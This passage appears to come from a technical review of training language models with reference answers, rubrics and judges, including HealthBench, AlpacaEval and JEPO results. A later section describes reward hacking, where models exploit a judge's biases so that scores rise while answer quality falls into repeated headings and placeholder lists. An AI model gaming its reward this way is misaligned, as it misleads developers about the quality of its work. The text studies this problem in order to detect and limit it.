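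Some prompts have no reference at all. Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Compute as Teacher*, have the model construct one from its own rollouts. For each prompt:

1. The model writes eight answers.
2. The starting model reads them and combines them into a single answer, which serves as the substitute reference.
3. The starting model turns this reference into a rubric of at least five yes-or-no criteria.
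4. GPT-4o checks each of the eight answers against the rubric. The reward is the share of criteria the answer meets, and GRPO updates the model.

Combining answers can bring together correct pieces from each. One might contain advice to see a doctor and another a question about medication, and the combined answer can include both. On mathematics problems, where answers can be checked, the combined answer was right about 1% of the time when all eight originals were wrong.

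They tested three small models on 500 HealthBench conversations.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Combining eight answers, no training | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| SFT on the combined answers | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| GRPO, GPT-4o compares answer with substitute reference | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| GRPO, rubric from substitute reference | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
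| GRPO, rubric from doctors | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

After training with its own rubrics, each model wrote better single answers than the untrained model produced by combining eight answers. Overall, these rubrics worked about as well as rubrics written by doctors. Using the substitute reference directly worked much less well. In that version, the judge checked whether the model's answer was equivalent to the reference, which is a poor test when many good answers exist.

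The substitute reference explains only part of the gain. Llama scored 0.29 before training, 0.34 after training with rubrics that came from the prompt alone, and 0.38 when the rubrics came from the combined answer.

This also isn't pure self-improvement, because GPT-4o judges whether each answer meets the criteria. GPT-4o also graded the final test, so the models may have learned to write answers that GPT-4o in particular scores highly. The researchers did penalise answers of more than 750 tokens, which blocks one common way of raising scores, writing longer answers.

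Improvement stopped once the model's answers became too similar, because combining them no longer produced anything better. The sharpening argument implies this limit when no outside reference adds information.

That limit would probably come sooner for poems. When combining answers, the model is told to find common themes and reconcile differences. If five of eight poems describe a train journey, the combined poem will probably describe one too, and a rubric based on it could penalise the other three for having a different subject. Jayalath and colleagues list creative writing among the tasks that lack a checker, but they tested only health questions and mathematics.

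## Whether longer post-training closes the gap

Shi and colleagues suggest that a model may need more training before it can make good use of references on open-ended tasks. They base this on their self-improvement results, broken down by type of prompt. They used GPT-4o to sort the prompts in AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard into four types: coding and mathematics, information seeking, reasoning and planning, and creative tasks. For each type, they compared a model that had judged its own answers using references with one that had judged them without references.

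Seeing the reference substantially helped both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B on coding and mathematics. On creative tasks, it still helped Llama considerably but helped Qwen less. The paper shows these results in a chart and gives no figures in the text. Llama had already undergone Meta's post-training, whereas Qwen had only had SFT on the Tülu 3 data. The researchers therefore propose that using references well on open-ended tasks "requires more extensive post-training".

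### How well the result supports the idea

The two models come from different families, so post-training is only one possible explanation for the gap. Llama may also be better at using a reference, as the team's judging tests suggest. Those tests used fully post-trained versions of both models, and the reference still helped Llama-3-8B more. Its accuracy rose by 5.2 points over the team's own reference-free prompt, while Qwen2.5-7B's rose by 2.9.

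The sorting adds uncertainty because GPT-4o had to assign each prompt to just one of four types, without definitions. A request for a program that writes haiku could go in either of two groups. The creative group may also be small. If 160 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts are creative, the choice of prompts alone could shift a win rate near 50% by almost 8 points either way. Comparing two models on the same prompts cancels some of that noise, but the reference's average effect on AlpacaEval was only about 5 points, so the difference between Llama and Qwen on creative tasks could easily be chance.

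A proper test would use one model family and vary only the post-training. Olmo 3 would suit this because its developers released a version after each stage. The versions that follow SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning could each go through Shi and colleagues' training twice, once with the reference in view and once without. If the idea is right, the benefit of the reference on creative prompts should grow from one version to the next. With 1,500 creative prompts, the margin of error on each win rate would be about 2.5 points. Several runs per version would show how much results vary by chance.

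Self-judging complicates the test because post-training could improve a model's judgments or its ability to learn from them. Repeating the runs with the same outside judge for every version would separate these two effects.

### Starting from a more fully trained model

In the closest existing experiment, Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 either with RLVRR, which takes its reward from reference answers, or with a reward model that doesn't see them. They ran each method on both the original model and Alibaba's post-trained version. The table shows RLVRR's lead over the reward model, in points.

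| Starting model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | IFEval | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, original | 1.3 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| 3B, post-trained | 2.0 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| 7B, original | 0.8 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| 7B, post-trained | 3.8 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

On AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, the two benchmarks that Shi and colleagues used, the lead is larger for the post-trained model at both sizes. This fits their idea, but three of the four increases are less than a point. On the two instruction-following tests, the lead shrinks in three of four cases. RLVRR searches for keywords, so the model never has to interpret a reference. The paper also doesn't report results for creative prompts separately.

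Post-training the models before RLVRR made little difference to their final Arena-Hard scores. The 3B model scored 35.3 when RLVRR started from the original version and 36.5 when it started from the post-trained one. The 7B model scored 54.9 and 55.8, respectively. But the 7B model's final AlpacaEval score was higher with the earlier post-training, at 41.4 compared with 33.6.

In Shi and colleagues' experiments with the ArmoRM reward model choosing the DPO pairs, SFT on references improved AlpacaEval scores but didn't make the DPO that followed more effective. DPO raised Llama's score by 24.2 points without SFT and by 20.0 points after it. For Qwen, the gains were 18.2 and 18.0. On Arena-Hard, doing SFT first slightly increased the gain from DPO for Llama and greatly reduced it for Qwen.

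### Training on more references

Longer post-training can also mean training the model to imitate more reference answers. Jiang and colleagues ran SFT on 10,000 and on 100,000 examples. The table shows the average score on their five open-ended benchmarks and the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| SFT examples | 3B, open-ended | 3B, MMLU | 7B, open-ended | 7B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
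| None | 9.6 | 66.8 | 11.6 | 74.2 |
| 10,000 | 26.7 | 66.1 | 36.3 | 75.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.5 | 60.4 | 38.5 | 70.9 |

The first 10,000 examples raised the 3B model's open-ended average by 17.1 points. The next 90,000 raised it by only 3.8 and lowered the model's MMLU score by 5.7. Most of the 7B model's later gain came from FollowBench, where it rose from 47.5 to 56.3, while its Arena-Hard score fell from 53.2 to 52.0.

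A model can learn from references without losing knowledge. RLVRR, which beat SFT on the open-ended benchmarks, also raised the 3B model's MMLU score slightly, to 67.9.

More data of this kind also does little to cover the many good answers that a single reference leaves out. Each new example adds another prompt with one answer from GPT-4o-mini, so the data covers more subjects but no more approaches to any one prompt. In the BLEUBERI experiments, repeating the same examples helped the Qwen models but not Llama.

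### More reinforcement learning

The best evidence that longer reinforcement learning with references can improve results comes from work on mathematical proofs. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced JEPO in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*. It rewards a group of rollouts when their reasoning makes the reference more probable. They trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and at both sizes the models trained with JEPO predicted held-out proofs better than those trained with SFT.

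When Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried JEPO on proofs, it only matched SFT, and the reasoning nearly disappeared. They point out that Tang and colleagues trained for about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate, and suggest that JEPO may need this much training on long answers.

Training length is probably not the whole explanation. Tang and colleagues report that, after an early phase in which both methods learned the answer format, JEPO was ahead of SFT at the same number of passes through the data. They also used larger models than the 3-billion-parameter ones in the later study, and a small KL penalty, which Kwiatkowski and colleagues left out of their main runs on long answers. JEPO also uses more compute per pass, because it generates several chains of reasoning for each prompt and SFT generates none.

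Much of JEPO's success on proofs depends on the part of its update that works like SFT. The 70B model improved much more slowly when Tang and colleagues cut that part's weight to 0.01, and levelled off at a worse score when they removed it. They suspect that reasoning about a proof produces only an outline, so the model still has to learn to write the proof itself. On problems with short answers, a low weight worked better, because a high one encouraged the model to memorise answers regardless of its reasoning.

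These results measure prediction only. Nobody graded the proofs the models wrote, so we don't know whether the extra training made them better.

A second experiment did grade the models' own answers. The training set had about 22,000 mathematics problems, and a program couldn't reliably check the answers to at least 40% of them. One version used RLVR when at least one rollout passed the program's check and JEPO when none did. On the test problems that the program couldn't check, a 70B judge model scored both this version and JEPO alone slightly above RLVR alone.

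RLVR also improved performance on those problems, so training on checkable tasks can carry over to similar tasks that a program can't check. It doesn't seem to carry over to fiction, since reinforcement learning alone didn't improve Olmo 3's stories.

For creative tasks, the length of training may matter less than whether the reward stays reliable, and a fixed reward is more likely to become unreliable. In the RAL experiments, a judge that kept learning allowed the model to overtake RLVR on number puzzles after thousands of steps.

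### When answers start to get worse

Training for too long against a fixed reward can make answers worse while their scores keep rising, a problem called over-optimisation. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it for reward models in 2023 and found that true quality rises, peaks and then falls. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that they also found that the gap between score and quality grows predictably. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows this, but each round helps less than the last.

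*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as a sum:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $B$ is the effect of the judge's biases (such as a preference for long answers), and $\epsilon$ is random error. A model can raise its score by improving quality or by exploiting the biases. Over-optimisation begins when $B$ keeps rising but quality stops improving.

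In their rubric experiments, Yang and colleagues used a stronger judge to track quality during training, and the results show how large the decline can be. The table gives that judge's scores, in percent, on separate test prompts for three sizes of Qwen3 trained on full rubrics.

| Model | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |
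| 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |

On science, the 8B model peaked after about 200 steps. Over steps 400 to 600, the reward on the training task averaged between 93% and 98% across all six runs, so a developer who watched only that number would have seen no problem. By then, though, many answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. On science questions, every late answer from the 8B model ran until it hit the length limit.

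The stronger judge has its own biases, but a constant bias would shift all its scores by the same amount, so it wouldn't make them fall while the training judge's scores rose.

Ignoring randomly chosen criteria during training slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science, the 8B model had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 when trained with the full rubric, and 16.4 points with about half of the criteria ignored. The advantage lasted when the researchers extended both runs to two passes through the data.

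Stopping at the peak is simpler, but finding the peak requires regular tests with a stronger judge. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge cost at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge, so it is practical for occasional tests but not for scoring every rollout.

Shi and colleagues' method limits this risk because the model makes all its judgments before DPO begins and then trains on them for only one pass. Repeating the cycle would give the model more chances to learn what its judge overrates. The reference answer might make those flaws harder to learn, but their experiments include only one cycle.

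### Longer training and variety

Longer training can also reduce variety, even when the judge makes no mistakes. Take the earlier 40/30/30 split between the journey, the bedroom and the farewell, with a reward for matching the reference's approach. Suppose each training step multiplies an approach's probability by $e^{\eta r}$, where $r$ is its average reward and $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the model starts with the references' shares $p_k$ and there is no KL penalty, its probabilities after $n$ steps are proportional to

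$$p_k\, e^{n \eta p_k}$$

This is the earlier formula for the KL-penalised model, with $n\eta$ in place of $1/\beta$, so training for longer has the same effect as weakening the penalty. With $\eta = 0.01$, the journey's share rises from 40% to 64% after 1,000 steps and to 99% after 5,000. Real training is less regular, but it also pushes the share up.

Additional post-training stages can reduce variety too. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much each stage changed variety in meaning across 15 tasks, as a percentage of the original Olmo 3 model's variety. They studied two lines of models, one trained to reason before answering and the other to answer directly.

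| Stage | Reasoning models | Direct-answer models |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left | 38 | 34 |

The two lines lost variety at different stages but ended up with similar amounts of it. Models that went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their variety. Turning off the reasoning didn't bring the lost variety back; for stories, it restored only about a seventh of the variety in meaning that post-training had removed.

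The form of the reward may also matter. The survey describes research on checkable tasks in which rewarding correct answers made a model's output less varied, while penalising wrong ones moved probability to answers the model hadn't tried.

Shi and colleagues expect more post-training to help, but a loss of variety could work against that benefit. More post-training might make a model better at identifying what makes the reference poem good, but it might also make the model's own poems so similar that all five it judges describe a train journey.
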